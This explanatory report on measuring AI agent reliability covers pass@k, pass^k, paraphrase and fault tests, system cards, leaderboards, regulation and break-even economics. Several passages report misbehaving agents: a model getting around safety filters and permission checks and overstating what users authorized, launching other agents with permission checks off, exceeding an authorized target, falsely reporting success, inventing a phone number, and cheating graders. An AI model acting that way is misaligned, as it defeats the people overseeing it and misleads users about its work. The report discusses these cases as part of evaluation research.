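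Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks, for example by renaming fields or changing how often tools fail. Fresh versions stop an agent from relying on memorized answers or wordings, but a developer could still use the same generator to produce unlimited training examples. They also wouldn't correct the false lesson about repeated payments, because every new version would contain the same flaw. A stricter test would keep some kinds of perturbation secret. If an agent handled familiar timeouts well but failed with unfamiliar faults of similar difficulty, its training was probably too narrow.

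Some evaluators already keep whole tasks secret. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave held-out test sets more weight in its Intelligence Index to prevent gaming. Private tasks or answers make up 60% of version 5, released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But secrecy makes faulty tasks harder to find. Cuadron and colleagues could check τ-bench because its tasks were public. A private benchmark therefore needs independent reviewers who can see the tasks and answers.

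## Who uses these tests in practice

Some developers report results from repeated runs when they launch a model, but they mostly use the runs to get a steadier average. A few leaderboards also rank models by whether repeated runs all succeed. Rewording and fault-injection tests are rarely used outside research. Neither the main US framework for AI risk nor the EU's AI Act specifies any of the three tests.

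### What developers report at launch

Developers usually publish a major new model with a system card, a long document on how they tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, reports scores averaged over five runs unless it states otherwise. The table shows five of the card's coding and science benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | Fable 5.1's average | Standard error |
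| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 5 | 89.1% | not stated |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | 5 | 67.4% | not stated |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 5 | 0.57 out of 1 | not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 15 | 55.8% | 1.6 to 2 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 10 | 52.6% | 3.5 to 4.5 points |

Anthropic reports no pass^k for these benchmarks, and no results with reworded tasks or broken tools.

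The averages seem reproducible. The public Terminal-Bench leaderboards list scores for two older Claude models using the same scaffold, with five runs per task on version 4.0 and three on the science version. These four scores differ from Anthropic's by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

It is harder to tell how often a model succeeds on the same task every time. The most useful clue is Anthropic's remark that on two-thirds of Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, a given model's success rate is either at least 80% or at most 20%. With an average of 52.6%, pass^5 could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 45%. Anthropic could have published the actual figure without any extra runs, because it already had ten results for each task. So the cost of repeated runs doesn't explain why developers leave out pass^k.

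Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 "leads on breadth and consistency" on FrontierSWE, a set of very long engineering projects. It supports this with a higher median score than Fable 5 (0.56 compared with 0.41) and the lowest share of outright failures among three Claude models, 5% of runs. Claude Opus 5 failed outright in 6%. With 34 tasks and five runs of each, that difference is one to three runs. The figures also describe how scores vary across all the runs, so they don't show whether five attempts at the same project gave similar results.

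Anthropic's standard errors also call for some caution. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they match the result of treating every run as independent, which gives 1.6 points for 990 runs at 55.8%. An error that small would be right for new tasks only if all 66 existing tasks were about equally hard for the model, which is unlikely. The same formula would give 1.9 points for Terminal-Bench-Science, but Anthropic reports about twice that. It attributes the larger error to the split between tasks that a model nearly always solves and tasks it nearly always fails. Part of the difference may instead come from the use of a different formula, in which case the true uncertainty on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is larger than the error reported in the card.

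An earlier Anthropic card had a section on τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k. The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card has no τ²-bench section and instead includes newer tests of office work, such as Toolathlon Verified and AutomationBench.

OpenAI's announcements focus on averages and cost. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science at less than a third of the cost.

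A 9-point gain on that benchmark is uncertain. If each model's score had a standard error of about 4 points, as in Anthropic's tests, and the errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 5.7 points. Running both models on the same 70 tasks makes the comparison more precise, so the gain may well be real, but checking this would require both models' results on each task.

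In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave a curve instead of a single score, showing how performance changed with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. Such a curve can reveal patterns that a single score hides. For example, on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1's score peaks at medium effort. At higher effort, it more often makes small changes to files outside the task, which the grader counts as failures. But each point on the curve is still an average, so the curve doesn't show whether repeated runs agree.

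The closest thing to fault injection in these launch documents is a test called "Broken Search Tool", which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists in its section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Given that placement, the test probably checks whether the model is truthful about the tool's failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which suggests a similar concern. Such honesty matters because agents that duplicated an action in Li's experiments usually reported success. A customer would also want to know how often the model recovers and finishes the task.

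Model launches also include safety tests in which a model never failed. OpenAI built one to see whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The improvement is large, but whether a 0% result rules out rare failures depends on the number of cases. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 runs without a failure. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

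Launch pages also describe single achievements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes three working electronic devices and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. Each example shows that the model can do something at least once, which is the kind of success pass@k measures.

### What leaderboards rank

Developers and buyers compare models by whichever figure appears first on a leaderboard. The table shows three evaluators that run every task or question several times.

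| Evaluator | Runs | Main figure | Rewording or faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | 6 per task | Task length at 50% success, with 80% alongside | Neither |
| Princeton University | 5 per task | Average of consistency, predictability and robustness | Both |
| Kelly and colleagues | 6 per question | Chance that 16 runs on four related questions all succeed | Related questions; no tools |

METR runs each task six times, which adds up to about 1,000 runs per model. In theory this takes about a day, but it usually takes one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and several people review runs in which the agent may have satisfied the grader without doing the task as intended. METR also publishes its raw data, which outside researchers have used to check the time horizons.

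METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform judgments about the risks of autonomous AI. In May, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A company choosing between current agents may therefore find that METR has published nothing on one of them.

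Princeton University's tracker is the only one of the three that ranks agents using both paraphrase and fault tests. It doesn't cover the latest models. The team hadn't yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 for the final paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several stronger models since. Keeping such a tracker current means repeating all the ordinary runs, paraphrase tests and fault tests for every new model.

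Google DeepMind hosts live scores for Humanity's First Exam on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of the 544 questions and keep the other 432 private, so developers can see what the test is like but can't train on most of it. They write that few benchmarks for leading models measure consistency across runs or variants, and that they know of none that measures both on basic text and image tasks.

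In this case, a developer runs a leaderboard that includes its own models, and a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades the answers. Some evidence suggests the grading is fair. An OpenAI model has the highest score, and when Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 check answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. However, the check couldn't find wrong answers that the grader had accepted, and those would raise a model's score.

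Elsewhere, averages still dominate. Even Artificial Analysis' τ³-Banking leaderboard leaves out pass^k, although its tasks come from the company that introduced the metric.

Leaderboards also differ in which runs they count. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer in its place. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the firm counted the substitute answers. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one of which included them. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, OpenAI said Fable 5.2's results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America.

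A score that includes the substitute answers best reflects what customers receive, since they also get the older model's answers. Excluding those tasks better measures the newer model alone but removes a real source of uneven performance. A buyer who expects to send many requests that trigger the safeguards would need the second figure that Vals AI provided.

Separate public rankings for safety are starting to appear. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. A success rate can count cheating as success, because an agent that cheats may still pass the grader. But the cheating rate is also an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent always cheats in one scenario or occasionally cheats in all of them.

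### What companies do when they deploy agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), the largest study of companies' own practice, surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 case studies based on interviews. Reliability was the biggest difficulty in development. Among the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% were evaluated mainly by people rather than by automated tests.

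Short runs and human checks are a sensible response to unreliable agents because they limit how far an error can spread and let a person catch it. They also reduce the need for a pass^k score, since an employee who reviews every result can discard a bad one and ask again. But the study predates the current generation of agents, and human review becomes harder as agents take on work that lasts hours.

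How much testing a company needs depends partly on whether a person approves the agent's work before it takes effect. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls this augmentation, and uses automation for cases where the agent's output is final. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation. The response suggests that this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their errors. The argument depends on reviewers noticing mistakes, which they are less likely to do when an agent is usually right or when checking its work takes almost as long as doing it.

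Some companies build benchmarks from their own customers' work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, draws CursorBench tasks from internal use and outside traffic, and runs them in the same scaffold its customers use. Using real requests and the customers' scaffold removes two of the main differences between a benchmark and actual use. Anthropic relays results in which Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% for $5.69. These figures show each model's average score and price per task, but not which model is more likely to give the same result twice.

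Companies can also monitor agents at work, which may reveal failures too rare to show up in a test of practical size. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it also launched other agents with permission checks switched off. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

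An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 runs. The broken permission checks are also a real example of the faults that testers inject on purpose, and the agent's response was more serious than an unfinished task. Monitoring finds a failure only after the agent has acted, and it misses failures that the monitor doesn't recognize. It suits reversible actions better than payments or deletions.

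### Requirements before release or use

The tests that developers have committed to running before a release mainly concern catastrophic harm. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for such risks, including help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. These evaluations can affect whether and how it releases a model, but they don't set a minimum for how consistently the model completes ordinary work.

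In an outside assessment, METR (2026) examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The assessment concerned the upper limit of the model's abilities, for which one strong result can be informative. Showing that a model is dependable would take many tasks and many runs of each.

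METR did the work under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. A buyer who wanted an independent reliability test would probably want the evaluator to control the published text.

In March 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues urged the US government to do more with reliability tests. They were responding to a request for advice on the security of AI agents from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The request covered the risk that a model may cause harm even when nobody has attacked or tampered with it. Princeton University's submission argues that unreliable behavior belongs in this category.

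Its main example is an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. The researchers call this a security weakness because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently. Customers can also try again, which strengthens the argument. If the policy forbids the refund and the agent approves it 60% of the time, a customer who asks twice will get it 84% of the time. The airline's risk is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so a high pass@k is bad.

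The submission recommends testing agents for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, as in the researchers' own study. Companies would set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from testing to real use, with higher ones for financial transactions than for internal research. They would also repeat the tests regularly, because providers update their models. OpenAI gives some support for this when it notes that its comparison figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

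The proposed method works well for finding agents that are clearly inconsistent, but it can't show that an agent meets the success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% that the researchers say autonomous agents in critical systems will probably need. Supporting the higher figure would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. Companies would therefore have to combine the tests with other protection, such as limits on what the agent can do. The submission calls for rollback and undo mechanisms for the same reason.

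The researchers also asked NIST to develop standard protocols for repeated runs, perturbations and confidence, help keep benchmarks free of errors, and write separate guidance for fields such as healthcare and finance. They point to industrial safety standards, which require lower failure rates where a failure would do more harm. They asked because the field had no agreed way to measure agents' reliability beyond accuracy. Their own experience shows why agreement takes time, since the submission relied on the preprint, whose formula for outcome consistency they later had to correct.

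NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, treats validity and reliability as part of trustworthy AI and calls for organizations to demonstrate both for a system they plan to deploy. But the framework is voluntary and lets organizations choose their own tests, so a company could follow it without repeating a task or rewording a request.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring such tests. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness, must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently over their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must also test them before sale or use, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance.

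These duties closely match the reasons for testing with repeated runs, paraphrases and fault injection. A provider could use pass^k or a robustness ratio to show that it has met the duties. The Act doesn't prescribe a number of runs or particular perturbations, so a provider might also try to rely on average accuracy and a few fault tests. Technical standards and regulators will have to settle how much evidence is enough. Many agents, including most coding assistants, fall outside the high-risk category.

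A July 2026 amendment also gave providers more time to meet the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

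## Replace the headline score or report both?

Hardly anyone argues for dropping average success. The researchers who have done the most to develop reliability tests want to publish those results alongside the average. A few others come close to replacing it, and those who defend a single number for tracking progress don't object to also reporting reliability.

### The positions

Rabanser and colleagues want reliability reported alongside accuracy. They also warn that good reliability scores are necessary for deployment but not sufficient, so companies would still need human oversight, trial runs and monitoring. Kelly and colleagues want evaluators to measure both whether a model can succeed at all (the ceiling) and whether it succeeds every time (the floor).

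*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, already reports both. It runs each task eight times and ranks agents by pass@1 because that score has a clear meaning, the chance that an agent succeeds on a randomly chosen task in a single run. It also reports pass@8 as a rough ceiling and pass^8 as a measure of consistency.

Two papers come close to recommending that the headline score be replaced. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of calls to online services, calls pass^5 "the operationally relevant statistic". *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a common evaluation format, calls pass^k the mathematically appropriate metric for agents in production. Its example is an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would get exactly these scores. The example is a good argument against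 judging such an agent by pass@3, but most leaderboards rank agents by their average score, which would be 70% here.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing how benchmarks grade each answer. Most give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

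Kalai and colleagues argue that separate tests for false answers aren't enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They would deduct points for errors and state the penalty in the question. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists ten popular benchmarks, nine of which, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Their proposal would replace the grading rule, but the score would still be an average over single runs.

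The case for one comparable number comes mainly from people who study long-term trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, describes a way to merge many benchmarks into one scale. A main author on METR's time-horizon paper writes that its most important result was the slope of the long-run trend, not any model's exact horizon.

### Success every time or just once

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) concludes that people should first decide what they want a score to mean, then design the evaluation to support that interpretation. The appropriate statistic depends on the decision being made.

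An agent that works unattended should ideally succeed every time, because nobody sees a failure before it takes effect. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test of this consistency, with 507 business tasks run 20 times each. A run succeeds only if the database ends with exactly the required changes. System errors count as failures, which makes sense for unattended work because they also leave the customer's request unfulfilled.

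Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it must have handled close to half of them almost every time. A company could give the agent only those tasks, but it would need the results for each task to identify them. It would also need more runs, since an agent that passes a task 20 times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 14% on it.

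When answers are easy to check, an agent may need to succeed only once in many attempts. A program can check a formal mathematical proof, so a mathematician can run an agent repeatedly and keep the first proof that passes. An agent that succeeds in 5% of runs has about a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 60 attempts. Its pass^60, the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, is practically zero, but that doesn't matter to a mathematician who needs only one valid proof.

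The cost per success matters more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates it as the total cost of all attempts, including failed runs, recovery and review, divided by the number of successes. At $2 per attempt, a proof would cost $40 on average, plus the mathematician's time.

This approach depends on a good check. Suppose the same agent writes programs, and the automated tests accept every correct program but also 1% of the faulty ones. About 16% of the accepted programs would then be faulty.

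Assessing dangerous abilities also requires reporting the best result a model achieves across repeated runs. If a model can carry out an attack in 2% of runs, someone who can try 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, and a single success would have been enough to show that the ability exists.

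Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. To find out what an agent can do at best, they can run a few expensive trials and help it past incidental obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA. The paper, which shares four authors with the Princeton reliability study, notes that reliability scores don't reveal this upper limit.

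### A break-even example

Even an agent that works unattended doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. Suppose a company earns $10 each time an agent completes a request and loses $200 each time it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average profit per request is

10p − 200(1 − p) = 210p − 200

The company breaks even when p is 200/210, or about 95.2%. It loses $11 per request at 90% success, and earns $3.70 at 97% and $7.90 at 99%.

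If a failure does L times as much harm as a success does good, the break-even success rate is L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues use the same formula for how confident a model should be before it answers a question instead of saying "I don't know".

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts dollar prices on other things a company cares about, such as delay and unanswered requests, and adds the cost of running the model. If each run cost $1, the break-even rate in the example would rise to 95.7%.

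The average profit depends only on the average success rate in real use. Suppose one agent always handles 96% of requests and always fails the other 4%, while another has a 96% chance of success on every request. Both will fail about four times in 100 requests and earn the company about $160. Their pass^5 scores would be 96% and 82%, but that difference doesn't affect profit, so the company would waste money by paying extra for the agent with the higher score.

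This assumes that every failure costs the same and that the costs simply add up. A company that could handle four failures a week but not 40 in one day would also need to know whether a single fault can make many requests fail at once.

### When other measures add something

An agent's average success rate in real use is the one that matters, and it may differ from the benchmark average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 97% of benchmark tasks, but on only 96% of those same successful tasks when users type casually. If half of the company's customers type casually, the real success rate will be about 95.1%, and the company will lose about 37 cents per request instead of earning the expected $3.70. If the company knows how often casual wording and broken tools occur, it can use paraphrase tests and fault injection to estimate the real rate in advance, weighting the accuracy under each condition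 by how common that condition is.

Pass^k matters when several runs of the same request must all succeed, for example when an airline owes five passengers the same refund. Of the two agents with 96% success, the first has a 96% chance of getting all five refunds right, and the second has an 82% chance.

The same isn't true of a job of five different tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the company's work, both agents have about an 82% chance of completing all five, because the first agent may encounter a task it always fails. The right statistic here is the success rate on the whole job, and a pass^5 from repeated runs of single tasks could be badly misleading.

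Confidence scores matter when the agent can pass doubtful requests to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best rule for doing so. If the agent's confidence is accurate, it should act only when that confidence is at least

1 − (cost of passing the task on / cost of a wrong action)

Both costs are measured against a correct action by the agent. In the example, a wrong action costs the company $210 more than a correct one. If an employee can always do the task correctly for $8, the agent should act only when it is at least 96.2% confident. If it overstated its confidence by five points, it would accept some requests with only a 91.2% chance of success and lose about $8.50 on each.

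An agent that loses money can become profitable if it knows when to ask for help. An agent that gets 90 of 100 requests right loses the company $1,100. If it instead passes 15 requests to the employee, including eight of the ten it would have got wrong, the company earns $460. If it chose the 15 at random, the company would still lose about $905. A headline score that counts a request for help as a failure doesn't show this benefit. Some agents also lack the skill needed to achieve it. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents' confidence barely distinguished successes from failures.

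### Should a reliability score be the headline?

The best argument for replacing the headline score is that ceiling scores stop separating models as they approach 100%, as pass@4 does on Humanity's First Exam. *APIFlow-Bench*, which ran 467 tasks five times on each of 19 models, shows the same effect with agents.

| Measure | Difference between best and worst model |
| --- | --- |
| Pass@5 (at least one success) | 7 points |
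| Pass^1 (average success) | 20.5 points |
| Pass^5 (five successes) | 44 points |

They calculate that chance alone would spread 19 equally good models over about seven points of pass^5. The observed spread is far larger, so pass^5 clearly separates these models, while pass@5 hardly separates them.

The case against the average is weaker, because the average also separated the models. For the strongest ones, pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average, so a buyer would judge them similarly from either figure. The gap was much larger for some cheap models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, at 26.3 points. Pass^5 is therefore most useful to buyers who want to save money.

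Raising k in pass^k can also widen the spread between models' scores without adding any information about the models. If two models have success rates of 99% and 98% on every task, their averages differ by one point, but their pass^50 scores are about 61% and 36%.

Faulty questions also limit pass^k as much as they limit the average. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stopped rising at around 93% because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors.

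Merging benchmarks into one scale is another way to deal with saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model, so a hard new test can extend the scale when an old one stops being useful. Researchers can then compare models from different years, forecast progress and look for sudden acceleration. A merged scale could also include reliability tests, so wanting one number doesn't by itself justify leaving them out.

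The average is easier than pass^k to compare across evaluators. They can estimate the average whether they run each task three times or ten. To compare pass^k, they must first agree on k, and three runs are too few to estimate pass^5 properly.

A single number works better for trends than for decisions about one agent. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used Epoch AI's index and found that its two main results pointed the same way on two other scales. But it warns that any such index flattens a varied set of abilities and that Epoch's supports only comparisons between models, so a company can't use it to find out whether an agent will reach a 95% success rate. Rankings can also be less certain than they look. When *Agent Evaluation Reliability* allowed for uncertainty, the order of many neighboring models was close to a coin toss.

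Another argument for one number is that it makes it harder for developers to pick a flattering measure. The concern is justified, because the Princeton profile has twelve metrics and even a weak agent can do well on one of them. Fixing the list in advance helps. Rabanser and colleagues say they chose their metrics before running experiments so that their expectation of slow progress wouldn't influence the choice. A leaderboard could require every developer to publish the same set of measures.

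The case for replacing the average with pass^k on general leaderboards is weak. Replacing it would hide information that many buyers need, and evaluators who already repeat their runs can publish both scores at almost no extra cost. They could also publish the number of successes on each task, so that readers could calculate the average, pass@k and pass^k themselves.

The case for changing the grading rule is stronger. An agent that stops and asks for help after an unclear payment error should score better than one that charges the customer twice, but an average of pass-or-fail grades can't show the difference if both count as failures. Choosing the penalty for each kind of error is difficult because the harm depends on how the agent is used. A reasonable solution would be to publish scores for several stated penalties, so that buyers could pick the one closest to the harm an error would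 do them.

### Higher thresholds for more autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. The break-even example supports this, because the success rate an agent needs depends on how well people check its work. Suppose an employee checks each result for $1 and catches nine out of ten failures before they do any harm. The expected loss from a failure falls from $200 to $20, and the break-even success rate falls from 95.2% to 70%. If the employee catches only half of the failures, the break-even rate is about 92%.

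The harm a failure does matters just as much. Rabanser and colleagues want 99.9% to 99.999% reliability from autonomous agents in high-stakes work. By the break-even formula, this corresponds to a failure that loses about 1,000 to 100,000 times what a success gains. That ratio is plausible for an industrial plant but far too high for an agent that sorts email. The 98% that METR's researcher suggests for some tasks corresponds to a ratio of 49.

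Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. If they are right, agents could become good enough for supervised work long before they can safely do the same work alone. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their own data would instead reach perfect reliability in about three years.

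*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that a company apply such thresholds by setting a minimum for each measure before testing begins, without combining the measures into one score. Separate minimums prevent an agent from offsetting broken rules with steady costs, and setting them early prevents the company from lowering them to fit the results.

With many minimums, though, a good agent can fail by chance. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of seven independent tests will pass all seven only about 70% of the time. The company therefore needs either enough runs for each test or fewer minimums that reflect its most serious risks.

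### Trials in real use

Some researchers doubt that any benchmark can settle whether an agent is ready for real work. Lee argues that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while tasks at work often depend on other people and change along the way. He expects the gap between the abilities evaluators can measure and those people care about to grow. Repeating or rewording a benchmark task doesn't close that gap.

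Kapoor and colleagues respond with what they call open-world evaluations, in which agents do long, messy tasks in real settings and researchers study the records closely. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where some login credentials were stored. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which a grader that checked only whether the app was published would have missed. The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had approved it.

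One success shows that an agent can publish an app but not how often it will. Kapoor and colleagues say that such trials can't cleanly rank models, because the variation between runs may be larger than the difference between agents. They want the trials to complement benchmarks, which give researchers a shared target. None of these authors clearly takes the stronger view that trials in real use matter more than any benchmark, but that view is persuasive for a company deciding whether to deploy a particular agent.

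A supervised trial measures the company's own success rate directly. In the example, the agent could propose an action for each real request, and an employee could approve or correct it. The trial would include the customers' actual wording and the company's tool failures, as often as they normally occur. If the agent's true success rate were 97%, the company would need about 800 requests for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate was above break-even. A busy service might receive that many in a day, while writing 800 realistic benchmark tasks would take far longer.

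The trial could also show whether the agent saves time. METR's researcher writes that converting time horizons into an actual speed-up would require data on how long people spend instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking its work. Randomized trials, in which chance decides who uses the agent, can compare the total time with and without it.

Trials have their own weaknesses. Employees may overlook errors, which would make the agent look better than it is. Customers and software change, so results go out of date. Even a trial of 800 requests would probably miss a disastrous error that happens once in 10,000 requests. Trials at different companies are also hard to compare, so buyers still need benchmarks to decide which agents to try.

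### Which statistic for which decision

| Decision | Statistic it needs |
| --- | --- |
| How fast is AI improving? | A merged index or time horizon, measured the same way over several years |
| Which agents are worth a trial? | Average success on the same tasks, with its uncertainty, plus pass^k |
| Will an unattended agent pay for itself? | Average success in real conditions, compared with the break-even rate |
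| Will casual wording or broken tools cause losses? | Accuracy under each condition, weighted by how often it occurs |
| Will the same request always get the right result? | Pass^k, with k set to the number of repeats |
| Will a job with several different parts succeed? | Success rate on the whole job |
| Can an agent find an answer that a program can check? | Pass@k and the cost per success |
| Does a model have a dangerous ability? | Pass@k for large k, or the best result with expert help |
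| Can the agent pass its likely failures to a person? | The share of requests it passes on, and its success rate on the rest |
| Could a rare failure cause serious harm? | The number of severe failures in a large sample, and evidence that safeguards block them |
| Is the agent ready to work without supervision? | Success and severe failures in a supervised trial, against minimums set in advance |
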